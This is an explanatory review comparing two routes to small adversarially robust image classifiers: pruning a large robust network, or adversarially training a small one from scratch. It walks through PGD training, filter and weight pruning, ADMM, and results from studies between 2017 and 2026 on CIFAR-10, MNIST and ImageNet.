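# Pruning a Large Robust Network or Training a Small One: How the Two Routes to Compact Robustness Compare

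## What are the two ways to obtain a small robust network?

An image classifier is adversarially robust if it still classifies an image correctly after someone has altered it slightly to cause a mistake. Robust networks tend to be large, but phones, cameras and cars often have little memory and computing power to spare, so engineers who want robustness on these devices need a small network. One way to get a small robust network is to train a large network to be robust and then prune it, which means removing most of it. The other is to start with a small network and train it to be robust.

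Both routes can produce networks of the same size, so they can be compared directly. The comparison also bears on the more basic question of whether robustness needs a large network in use or only during training. Most direct experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and use small image datasets, such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

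An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one but that the network gets wrong. Researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make. For images, this budget usually applies to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most 8.

An ordinary network has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a standard residual network that classified 92.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under attack with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 0.8%.

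Their remedy was to change the quantity that training minimizes. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small at the worst input within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

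Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. The condition under "max" keeps every pixel's change within ε, and 𝔼 is an average over the data. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

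$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function discards everything except that direction, so every pixel moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then pulls any pixel that has gone past the budget back to the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2. Take a pixel with the value 100 whose gradient stays positive throughout. It moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and there it stays for the last three steps. (In practice the attack begins from a random point within the budget rather than from the image itself.)

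In each round of adversarial training, the algorithm runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights using the perturbed images in place of the originals. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that reduces the whole min-max objective when the loss is smooth. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments. Seven attack steps need seven extra gradient calculations, so one update takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

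Each result consists of clean accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a named attack. A pair such as 79.4/43.7 gives clean accuracy first. Robust accuracy depends on how strong the attack is, and later work often checks it with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks that is generally stronger than PGD alone.

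### How pruning works

Pruning has three stages: train a large network, remove part of it, and train the remainder further to recover the lost accuracy (fine-tuning). Pruning methods differ mostly in what they remove and how they choose it.

Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, used a very simple rule. A convolutional layer consists of filters, each of which scans the layer's input and produces one output map. Their method sums the absolute values of the weights in each filter and deletes the filters with the lowest sums. It then copies the remaining weights into a new, narrower network and fine-tunes that network.

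Suppose a layer has 4 input channels and 8 filters of size 3 × 3, so it holds 4 × 8 × 9 = 288 weights. The next layer also has 8 filters of size 3 × 3, with one input channel for each of the 8 maps the first layer outputs, so it holds 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 weights.

*Structured pruning* removes whole filters. Removing 4 of the 8 filters leaves the first layer with 144 weights and 4 output maps instead of 8. The weights in the next layer that applied to the missing maps can also be removed, which shrinks that layer from 576 weights to 288. Both layers are narrower but still ordinary dense layers, so any hardware runs them faster.

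*Unstructured pruning* removes single weights. It can also leave the first layer with 144 of its 288 weights, but those are scattered across all 8 filters, so the layer still produces 8 maps and the next layer still has 576 weights. The software records which weights are removed in a mask, an array of zeros and ones of the same shape as the weights. In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019) write the pruned weights as M ⊙ θ, the mask multiplied by the weights entry by entry. The resulting sparse network keeps its original width and saves time only on hardware or software built for sparse arithmetic.

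Whether pruning is structured or unstructured affects what "the same network, trained from scratch" means. After structured pruning, the natural baseline is a small dense network with random starting weights. After unstructured pruning, it is a wide sparse network with the same mask and new random values for the surviving weights. It is a mistake to build the structured baseline by zeroing whole filters in a wide network. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* that the usual schemes scale random starting weights to the layer's shape, so the zeroed version starts with differently scaled weights and often ends up less accurate.

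"50% pruned" can also mean two different things: half of the weights remain if the figure counts weights, but only about a quarter remain if it counts filters in every layer. A convolutional layer has (input channels) × (filters) × (kernel area) weights, so halving the width of every layer halves the first two factors and leaves a quarter of the weights. In the example above, if the second layer also loses half of its filters, it drops from 576 weights to 144. The rule is approximate because the first layer always takes three colour channels and the last always produces one output per class, so the weights in each of those layers only halve. *MobileNets* (2017), a paper on image classifiers for mobile devices, gives the same rule for its "width multiplier" α, which multiplies the number of parameters by roughly α². A network cut from width factor 4 to width factor 1 therefore keeps about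 a sixteenth of its weights.

The number of weights also does not determine the amount of computation. In experiments by Li and colleagues, one pruned version of VGG-16 had 64% fewer weights but only 34% fewer arithmetic operations.

### The evidence that robustness needs a large network

Mądry and colleagues argued that adversarial training requires more network capacity than ordinary training, and they gave a geometric reason. Suppose a straight line separates two groups of points, and a small square around each point marks everywhere an attacker could move it. The line may cut through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids them all has to bend much more, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

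They tested this on MNIST, starting with a very small network that had 2 filters in the first layer, 4 in the second, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They then kept doubling it. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks became constant classifiers, giving the same answer for every image, although ordinary training at the same size produced an accurate network. The small network may be unable to represent a robust solution, or training may fail to find one that it can represent.

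On CIFAR-10 they compared their residual network with a version ten times as wide, which by the arithmetic above has roughly a hundred times the weights. With adversarial training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points, from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by only 2.1 points, from 43.7% to 45.8%. With ordinary training, it raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The extra width therefore helped adversarial training more, though on this dataset most of the benefit was in clean accuracy.

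The same paper reports that a robust MNIST network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of those 3 had a single non-zero weight. One layer of one digit classifier is weak evidence, but it suggests that a large network may contain a lot that could be removed after adversarial training.

### The evidence that pruning is unnecessary

The early view in ordinary training was that pruning gives the better small network. Li and colleagues reported an error of 6.94% for a pruned ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and 8.69% for a network of the same shape trained from scratch. They took this as a sign that small networks are hard to train.

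Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, suspected that the scratch networks had not had a fair chance. They repeated the comparison for several pruning methods, with two baselines:

- **Scratch-E** trains the small network for as many epochs (passes through the training data) as the large network had.
- **Scratch-B** gives the small network the same computation as the large one had. A small network needs fewer operations per image, so this means more epochs.

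If the large network trained for 90 epochs and pruning halved the operations, Scratch-E runs for 90 epochs and Scratch-B for 180. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, Liu and colleagues at most doubled the epochs, even where equal computation would have allowed more. They also didn't count the computation used for fine-tuning, which slightly favours pruning. Wang and colleagues do count it, so their Scratch-B runs for K₁ × (F₁/F₂) + K₂ epochs, where K₁ and K₂ are the training and fine-tuning epochs and F₁ and F₂ are the operations of the large and small networks. With 20 epochs of fine-tuning, Scratch-B in the example above would run for 200 epochs.

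The table shows selected results as clean accuracy in per cent. The weight shares in the first four rows come from counts by Li and colleagues, who designed those pruned networks.

| Network and dataset | Removed | Pruned, fine-tuned | Scratch-E | Scratch-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | filters (64% of weights) | 93.41 | 93.62 | 93.78 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | filters (14% of weights) | 92.67 | 92.54 | 93.05 |
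| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | filters (32% of weights) | 92.69 | 92.89 | 93.60 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | filters (11% of weights) | 72.29 | 72.55 | 72.91 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 90% of filters | 89.17 | 91.02 | 91.93 |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95% of single weights | 92.35 | 91.23 | 91.55 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of single weights | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

With structured pruning, the small dense network trained from scratch matched or beat the pruned one. The fifth row is more informative than the first four, three of which involve quite mild pruning. In that row, the scratch network was ahead by almost two points even with equal epochs. The second row shows that most of the reversal of the earlier result came from training the baseline better. It uses the same pruned shape for which Li and colleagues had reported 8.69% error, or 91.31% accuracy, from scratch. The new scratch runs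 reached 92.54% and 93.05%, while the pruned network did slightly worse than before.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the weights a pruned network inherits are of little use to it, and that any value of structured pruning lies in finding good layer widths. (The lottery ticket hypothesis, published at about the same time, holds that a pruned network does need the large network's original starting values.) They found an exception in unstructured pruning, where the wide, sparse networks mostly did worse on ImageNet when trained from scratch than when they kept their inherited weights. The same happened in some cases on CIFAR-10 with 95% of the weights removed. They also granted that pruning saves time if the large network has already been trained or if several sizes are needed.

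Their result has since turned out to depend on the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues objected that Liu and colleagues had used a far too low learning rate, 0.001, for fine-tuning when they reproduced the filter-pruning method. They ran their own comparison with a ResNet-34 on 100 of the ImageNet classes, pruning the first layer in each residual block. With half of those filters removed, the network trained from scratch reached 82.90% accuracy. A network pruned after 30 epochs and then trained for 90 more at a high learning rate reached 85.48%, for the same total number of epochs. When they shortened the first phase so that the total computation also matched, the pruned network still led with 50% of the filters removed, at 84.85%, but fell slightly behind with 95% removed, at 75.79% against 76.67%. They add that a better schedule might exist for the scratch network too, so the comparison could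 continue indefinitely. The original claim still holds to the extent that, in ordinary training, a small dense network trained for enough epochs comes close to a pruned one and sometimes beats it.

None of these experiments involved an attacker. The argument for skipping the large network depends on the small one training well by itself. The tiny MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues did so under standard training, but with PGD adversarial training they predicted the same class for every input, and extra epochs would not obviously fix that. Sehwag and colleagues noticed this conflict in 2019, as did Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*. The two groups ran the first comparisons that used adversarial training for both routes, testing whether a small network trained from scratch still performs as well as a pruned one.

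## Does a pruned network beat a dense network of the same shape?

Structured pruning allows the cleanest test, because researchers can compare the pruned network with a dense one of the same layer widths trained adversarially from scratch. Both networks use the same memory and run at the same speed, so any gap in robust accuracy must come from how their weights were obtained.

Three groups compared pruned networks with dense networks of the same shape in 2019 and 2020. Ye et al. and Sehwag et al. found that the pruned network was usually more robust. Wang, Liao et al. (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, found almost no difference with plain filter pruning.

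### Pruning during adversarial training

Ye and colleagues shrink the unwanted filters while adversarial training continues, which gives the rest of the network time to adjust. Ordinary pruning removes parts of the network suddenly and then repairs the damage. To shrink the filters, they use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique that splits a hard optimization problem into easier ones.

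The hard part here is the limit on size. Layer i may keep at most nᵢ filters with non-zero weights, and gradient descent cannot handle that limit directly, because a count of filters has no slope to follow. ADMM gets round this by storing each layer twice. The first copy, θᵢ, holds the weights that classify images, and these can all be non-zero. The second copy, zᵢ, must obey the limit at all times. A third array, uᵢ, keeps a running total of the differences between the two. Round k then has three steps:

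$$\theta^{k} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right] + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \left\|\theta_i - z_i^{k-1} + u_i^{k-1}\right\|^2$$

$$z_i^{k} = \Pi_{S_i}\left(\theta_i^{k} + u_i^{k-1}\right)$$

$$u_i^{k} = u_i^{k-1} + \theta_i^{k} - z_i^{k}$$

The first line is adversarial training with an added penalty that grows as θᵢ moves away from zᵢ − uᵢ. PGD computes the perturbation δ as usual, and the optimizer then lowers the sum of the adversarial loss and the penalty. The constant ρ, set to 0.001 in these experiments, controls the strength of the penalty.

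The second line can be solved exactly. Sᵢ is the set of all weight arrays that obey the limit, and Π gives the member of that set closest to θᵢ + uᵢ. To find it, the algorithm sums the squared weights in each filter, keeps the nᵢ filters with the largest sums and sets the others to zero. The third line updates the running total.

If a weight of 0.3 belongs to one of the weakest filters in its layer, the projection sets its copy in z to 0, so u becomes 0.3. In the next round the penalty pulls the weight towards −0.3. If training only brings the weight down to 0.2, u rises to 0.5 and the pull gets stronger. A weight that contributes little to robustness soon shrinks. But if the adversarial loss keeps a filter's weights from shrinking, θ + u for that filter grows each round, and the filter may eventually displace one that the projection used to keep. The choice of filters can therefore change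 during training. The final choice is not guaranteed to be the best, since the loss of a deep network has many local minima.

Ye and colleagues prune every layer by the same ratio, so a network pruned from width factor 16 to 4 should have the same layer widths as one built at width factor 4. In a ResNet, however, each block adds its output to its input, channel by channel, so the network only shrinks fully if both keep the same channels. The limit above applies to each layer separately, and the paper does not mention matching the channels, so the pruned ResNets may be somewhat larger than their dense counterparts. They also tested LeNet, a simpler, older design without these connections.

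### Results for ResNet and LeNet

In the ResNet experiments, width factor 16 is the standard ResNet-18, and width factor 1 has a sixteenth as many filters in each layer. The attacker had a budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10, and a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Ye and colleagues pruned from several starting sizes, and the "best pruned" column takes the result with the highest robust accuracy.

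| Network and dataset | Final width factor | From scratch | Best pruned | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.16/34.40 | 64.52/38.01 | 3.61 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 71.16/42.45 | 73.36/43.17 | 0.72 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 77.35/44.99 | 78.85/47.19 | 2.20 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 77.26/47.28 | 81.83/48.00 | 0.72 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10.00/10.00 | 53.30/32.41 | 22.41 |
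| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 55.03/33.29 | 62.10/35.55 | 2.26 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 65.01/36.30 | 70.59/37.93 | 1.63 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 72.80/37.67 | 71.93/39.00 | 1.33 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1 | 11.35/11.35 | 97.31/92.16 | 80.81 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2 | 11.35/11.35 | 98.31/93.93 | 82.58 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 98.15/91.38 | 98.87/94.77 | 3.39 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 8 | 98.85/93.51 | 99.01/95.44 | 1.93 |

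The three enormous gains come from scratch networks that became constant classifiers. These score 10.00% on CIFAR-10 and 11.35% on MNIST, which is the share of test images that show the digit 1. Pruned networks of the same widths worked well, unless the starting network had failed too. (Pruning the MNIST network from width factor 2 to 1 turned one constant classifier into a smaller one.)

In the other nine rows the gain ranges from 0.72 to 3.61 points, with a median of 1.93. Comparing the best of up to four pruned networks with a single network trained from scratch favours pruning, but it does not change which does better, since all ten pruned ResNets beat the dense network of the same width on both clean and robust accuracy. At width factor 1, the four pruned networks scored between 37.78% and 38.01%, all at least 3.3 points above the network trained from scratch.

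The smaller gains are less certain. Ye and colleagues give one figure per entry in these tables and do not report how much results vary between runs. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, before counting any variation in training. The two ResNet gains of 0.72 points could easily be due to chance if considered alone, but the overall result is convincing because it is consistent across sizes and networks.

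Clean accuracy often improved more than robust accuracy. Pruning raised clean accuracy by 7.4 points for the smallest ResNet and by 4.6 points for the ResNet at width factor 8. The only network in the table that lost clean accuracy was the LeNet at width factor 8 on CIFAR-10, which fell by 0.9 points on clean images but gained 1.3 points under attack.

A network can also appear robust because its gradients mislead the attack. Ye and colleagues checked for this on MNIST by attacking the pruned networks with adversarial examples made on the large unpruned ones. If the pruned networks only had misleading gradients, these transferred examples should have fooled them more often than PGD run on the pruned networks themselves. The transferred examples fooled them less often in 26 of 27 combinations, and in the remaining one the two attacks were almost level (95.37% accuracy against 95.44%). The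 best pruned network also stayed ahead of the network trained from scratch under a different attack, Carlini and Wagner's C&W, with 95.08% accuracy against 91.42% at width factor 4 and 95.62% against 93.57% at width factor 8.

Filter pruning was also the least favourable choice for the pruning side. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues found that it gave lower clean and robust accuracy than removing single weights or removing the same position from all the filters in a layer.

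### Pruning first and retraining afterwards

ADMM is more elaborate than what most people call pruning. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues tested a simpler method on the same ResNets. They finished adversarial training, cut the filters, and then retrained adversarially. Without the retraining, almost every network dropped to 10% accuracy.

The next table shows how many points of robust accuracy each pruned network was ahead of the network trained from scratch at the same final width. The first number in each cell is for ADMM and the second is for the simpler method.

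| Starting width factor | Pruned to 1 | Pruned to 2 | Pruned to 4 | Pruned to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.50 / +3.65 | | | |
| 4 | +3.38 / +2.37 | +0.69 / +0.64 | | |
| 8 | +3.61 / +2.65 | +0.72 / +0.89 | +0.50 / +0.20 | |
| 16 | +3.59 / +1.78 | +0.41 / −0.31 | +2.20 / +1.18 | +0.72 / −0.88 |

The simpler method beat training from scratch in eight of the ten cases. Both losses were among the four cases that began with the full ResNet-18. Pruning from 16 to 2 gave 69.47% clean accuracy and 42.14% robust accuracy, both lower than the 71.16% and 42.45% from training from scratch. Pruning from 16 to 8 gave higher clean accuracy than training from scratch (80.79% against 77.26%) but lower robust accuracy (46.4% against 47.28%).

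Ye and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their main finding, and most cells are. They also point out that ADMM helps most when the starting network is much larger than the final one, as with pruning from 16 to 1. When the sizes were closer, the simpler method did about as well, and in two cases slightly better. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, they report that the simpler method failed altogether at high pruning ratios, while ADMM still gave good results.

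So part of the advantage depends on the pruning method. Halving the width of a trained ResNet-18 and then retraining it would have produced a slightly less robust network than training a half-width network from scratch.

### VGG-16 under adversarial and ordinary training

Sehwag and colleagues also pruned in the conventional order, but gradually. They trained a VGG-16 adversarially on CIFAR-10, removed the filters with the smallest weights first, following Li and colleagues, and fine-tuned for five epochs. They repeated the pruning and fine-tuning 40 times to reach the target size.

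The fine-tuning had to be adversarial too. At a pruning ratio of 75%, the pruned network had 10% accuracy without fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised clean accuracy to 87.9%, but accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 was only 2.8%. Adversarial fine-tuning gave a robust accuracy of 47.6%.

The comparison network was made by removing an equal fraction of filters at random from each layer and training what was left from scratch. The comparison was run once with adversarial training for both networks and once with ordinary training for both. The results for ordinary training include only clean accuracy.

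| Pruning ratio | Adversarial, from scratch | Adversarial, pruned | Ordinary, from scratch | Ordinary, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.3/44.9 | 80.5/45.3 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| 75% | 72.1/42.7 | 75.5/47.6 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| 90% | 59.2/37.8 | 69.0/41.6 | 84.7 | 88.9 |

At 90% pruning, the pruned network beat the dense network of the same shape by 9.8 points in clean accuracy and 3.8 points in robust accuracy. Under ordinary training, its lead in clean accuracy was 4.2 points. Sehwag and colleagues concluded that pruning helps more when a network has to be robust as well as accurate.

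The paper reports two clean accuracies for the network pruned by 75%, 75.5% in one table and 78.5% in another, with the same robust accuracy in both. One is presumably a mistake, so the network's lead in clean accuracy over the one trained from scratch is either 3.4 or 6.4 points. Strangely, robust accuracy also rises as the pruning ratio goes from 50% to 75%. The unpruned VGG-16 was not an especially strong starting network, since its robust accuracy was only 43.3%, lower than that of even the half-size network trained from scratch.

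The paper does not make clear what the pruning ratio counts. Its formal definition counts weights, and it describes 90% pruning as tenfold compression. But for structured pruning, its mask has one entry per filter, and the networks trained from scratch lose a fraction of their filters. The two readings agree if one counts only the weights inside the deleted filters, not the matching input weights in the next layer. The ratio therefore most likely counts filters, in which case the network pruned by 90% keeps about 1% of its weights and the compression is nearer a hundredfold.

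The two networks may not have had exactly the same shape, either. Every layer of the scratch network was smaller by the same fraction. But Sehwag and colleagues mention that at 90% pruning, some layers of another network lost all their filters, which suggests that their method did not remove the same fraction from every layer.

The ordinary-training columns give the most reason for doubt. Liu and colleagues found that small dense networks trained from scratch matched or beat filter-pruned ones under ordinary training, but here they do worse at every ratio. If the scratch networks were already underperforming under ordinary training, some of the gap under adversarial training probably has the same cause.

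### A test where filter pruning gained little

Wang, Liao and colleagues compared several pruning methods on ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Their filter pruning also follows the rule of Li and colleagues. They removed the same percentage of filters from each layer in a single step, then retrained the network adversarially. For comparison, they adversarially trained a network with the same structure as the pruned one, starting from random weights. They trained with ten-step PGD and tested with 100 steps, again on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

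| Network | Filters removed | Random weights | Inherited weights | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30% | 82.24/46.58 | 83.62/46.61 | +0.03 |
| ResNet-18 | 60% | 80.64/46.22 | 82.61/48.08 | +1.86 |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 80.34/45.50 | 78.87/46.24 | +0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 30% | 80.27/44.38 | 77.05/43.91 | −0.47 |
| VGG-16 | 60% | 78.52/44.21 | 77.13/44.21 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 90% | 74.24/42.39 | 69.38/41.20 | −1.19 |

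Across the six rows, the pruned networks average 0.16 points higher in robust accuracy and 1.3 points lower in clean accuracy than the networks trained from scratch. Wang, Liao and colleagues wrote that the inherited weights gave "little or no improvement" for this method, in agreement with Liu and colleagues. The ResNet results lean towards pruning, but the scratch network has higher clean accuracy in all three VGG-16 rows, and the pruned network does not have higher robust accuracy in any of them.

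Another structured method, network slimming, gave a different result. It ranks channels across the whole network and removes the least important, which leaves layers with unequal widths. A dense network with the same widths, trained from random weights, was less robust in all five cases. On ResNet-18 the pruned network led by 3.64 points with 30% removed and by 3.42 points with 60% removed. On VGG-16 it led by only 0.24 to 0.55 points. The pruned network also had higher clean accuracy in every case, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Even within this one paper, whether the pruned network does better depends on the rule for choosing what to remove.

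### Why the results differ

The clearest disagreement is over VGG-16 at 90%. Sehwag and colleagues found a large advantage for pruning and Wang, Liao and colleagues found a disadvantage, although both ranked filters in the same way. Their figures side by side show where the difference lies:

| VGG-16, 90% pruning ratio | From scratch | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | 59.2/37.8 | 69.0/41.6 |
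| Wang, Liao and colleagues | 74.24/42.39 | 69.38/41.20 |

The pruned networks are within half a point of each other, but the scratch networks are 15 points apart on clean accuracy and 4.6 points apart on robust accuracy. The second group's attack ran for ten times as many steps, which should have made its scratch network look worse. The unclear pruning ratio doesn't help explain the gap either. If Sehwag and colleagues were counting weights after all, their scratch network was the larger of the two and should have done better.

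Sehwag and colleagues' baseline therefore looks weak, possibly because of how they built it. They do not report whether they rebuilt the network at its smaller size. If they instead "removed" random filters by masking them in a full-width VGG-16, the remaining weights started at the wrong scale, a mistake that Wang, Qin and colleagues later warned about. A shorter or less suitable training schedule could also have weakened the baseline.

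A weak baseline is less likely to explain the results of Ye and colleagues, who trained their scratch networks more carefully. For example, they doubled the training time if the loss was still falling. Their full ResNet-18 reached 82.71/49.31 and the one trained by Wang, Liao and colleagues reached 82.84/49.40, so the two groups started with networks that performed almost equally well.

The two studies produced networks of different sizes. Wang, Liao and colleagues left ResNet-18's shortcut connections alone, so the channels between blocks kept their full width. Removing 90% of the filters inside the blocks then leaves roughly a tenth of the weights, which is between width factors 4 and 8 in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. The largest ResNet gains came at width factor 1, with about 1/256 of the weights. The VGG-16 with 90% of its filters removed is much smaller, with something like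 150,000 weights, but its size is still closer to that of the ResNet at width factor 2, where even ADMM gained less than a point.

The pruning method also matters. Wang, Liao and colleagues pruned full-size networks once and retrained them, so their results are best compared with the bottom row for the simpler method in the earlier table. The gains in that row were +1.78, −0.31, +1.18 and −0.88 points, an average of 0.44, compared with an average of 1.73 for ADMM. The two groups therefore hardly disagree, since both found that pruning a full-size network once may or may not beat training from scratch. Ye and colleagues also found that gradual pruning during adversarial training does better, with the largest advantage for very small networks.

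None of these comparisons isolates a single factor. The three groups used different schedules, amounts of training, and rules for choosing which epoch to report.

### Later tests

Researchers have since tested pruned robust networks more strictly, but mostly against other pruned networks. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) ran the available code for eleven methods and measured robustness with AutoAttack instead of PGD alone. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ADMM filter pruning, robust accuracy was 42.68% with half of the filters removed, 40.79% with 75% removed and 37.30% with 90% removed. They estimate that the original PGD figures were about two to three points too high.

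That correction is larger than most of the gains over training from scratch. The scratch networks would presumably lose some accuracy under AutoAttack too, and if they lost the same amount, the gap would stay the same. But the benchmark includes no small dense networks trained from scratch, so it can't be used to check this.

The benchmark shows that the choice of pruning method can matter a lot. With 90% of the structure removed from ResNet-18, the four structured methods ranged from 28.56% to 44.30% robust accuracy. That spread of almost 16 points is several times the size of any gap between a pruned network and one successfully trained from scratch in the 2019 and 2020 experiments. A comparison that uses one pruning method may therefore be weak evidence about pruning in general.

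*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for pruning. The researchers pruned the layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it until it converged. Robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy as they removed more of the network, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial. Sehwag and colleagues had seen the reverse in VGG-16, where 90% pruning lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points and robust accuracy by only 1.7 points.

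Nobody appears to have repeated the same-shape comparison in 2025 or 2026 with adversarial training on both sides. In the closest recent work, *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) studied what happens when hardware faults set some of a network's weights to zero. They adversarially trained a three-layer MNIST network and removed up to 80% of its individual weights, but they did not train a small dense network for comparison. Before they introduced any faults, mean accuracy over five runs under PGD with a budget of 0.3 was 91.17% without pruning (standard deviation 0.92 points) and 89.59% with 80% of the weights removed (standard deviation 1.28 points). *Small LLMs* (2026) compares pruning with training from scratch, but for language models and without adversarial training.

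## Were the two routes compared on equal terms?

In the same-shape experiments, the pruned network beat a successfully trained scratch network by at most about five points of robust accuracy, and often by less than two. Training time, learning rates, the choice of which epoch to report and the strength of the attack can each shift a result by a point or more. Some differences in these settings favoured the pruned network, and others may have held it back.

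### Training effort

A pruned network usually gets more training than the small network it is compared with, because it goes through adversarial training both before and after pruning. In their 2019 experiments on VGG-16, Sehwag and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 adversarial epochs in total, but they do not say how long they first trained the large network.

*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a different pruning method and a shorter schedule. It gives every weight an importance score, trains the scores against adversarial examples while the weights stay fixed, and keeps the weights with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 this takes 220 epochs: 100 to train the large network, 20 to train the scores and 100 to fine-tune. ADMM pruning takes 300 by the same count, because its pruning stage lasts 100 epochs.

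Each epoch of adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Ten-step PGD takes ten forward-backward passes (one gradient calculation each) per batch, and updating the weights takes one more, for a total of eleven. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 an epoch has 391 batches and takes 4,301 passes.

If the 220-epoch schedule produces a dense network half as wide as the original, one pass through the original takes about as much arithmetic as four passes through the smaller network.

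| Stage | Epochs | Forward-backward passes | Cost in small-network passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the large network | 100 | 430,100 | 1,720,400 |
| Decide what to prune | 20 | 86,020 | 344,080 |
| Fine-tune the small network | 100 | 430,100 | 430,100 |
| Total | 220 | 946,220 | 2,494,580 |

A scratch network trained for 100 epochs would get 430,100 small-network passes, about a sixth of the pruning route's computation. It would need 580 epochs to match that computation, as in Scratch-B. If the pruning were unstructured, the scratch network would be wide and sparse, and each pass on ordinary hardware would take about as much computation as a pass through the unpruned network, so 220 epochs would be enough. If 90% of the filters were removed from every layer, a pass would take about a hundredth as much computation, and the scratch network would need 12,100 epochs, which makes equal computation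 an impractical standard at extreme pruning ratios.

Ye and colleagues came closest to giving both routes the same number of epochs. They trained all their CIFAR-10 networks for at least 300 epochs, but they do not say how long pruning took. They ran 30 rounds of ADMM. Their published algorithm processes one batch per round, but 30 batches could hardly prune a network, so each round presumably lasted much longer.

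In one experiment with HYDRA, extra training alone did not put the pruned network ahead. Sehwag and colleagues pruned the same trained VGG-16 several times with the same schedule, changing only the starting values of the importance scores. When the scores started in proportion to the weights, the network with 90% of its weights removed reached 49.5% robust accuracy. When they started at random, it reached 44.8% to 45.2%, slightly less than the 45.6% of a sparse network trained from scratch. At 95%, the random-score networks were again level with the scratch network. All the pruned networks had inherited weights and 220 epochs of training, so at these ratios the lead depended on which weights the method kept.

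The result was different at 99%, where even the random-score networks reached about 36.5%, compared with 24.6% for networks trained from scratch. It is also possible that a scratch network would have improved with 220 epochs of its own.

### Learning rates and retraining

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Training normally starts with a high rate, which lets the weights change a lot, and ends with a low one, which lets them settle. Fine-tuning often raises the rate again, and this second cycle gives the pruned network another chance to find a better solution. A small network trained from scratch normally gets one cycle.

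In ordinary training, this can determine the result of the comparison, as it did when Wang, Qin and colleagues retrained their pruned ResNet-34 at a high learning rate.

Retraining can improve even a network whose weights were removed at random. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, trained a ResNet-18 to convergence on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then removed half of the weights, trained the network to convergence again, and repeated this until one sixty-fourth of the weights remained. They tested nine pruning methods this way, six based on the size of the weights and three random.

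After the first halving, mean clean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.3% for the six size-based methods and from 85.5% to 86.7% for the three random ones. Since random pruning also improved accuracy, careful selection of weights cannot explain the gain. The most likely explanation is the second round of training, although the smaller network may also have overfitted less. The nine unpruned networks should have been equivalent but ranged from 84.43% to 86.31%, so a one-point gain in a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

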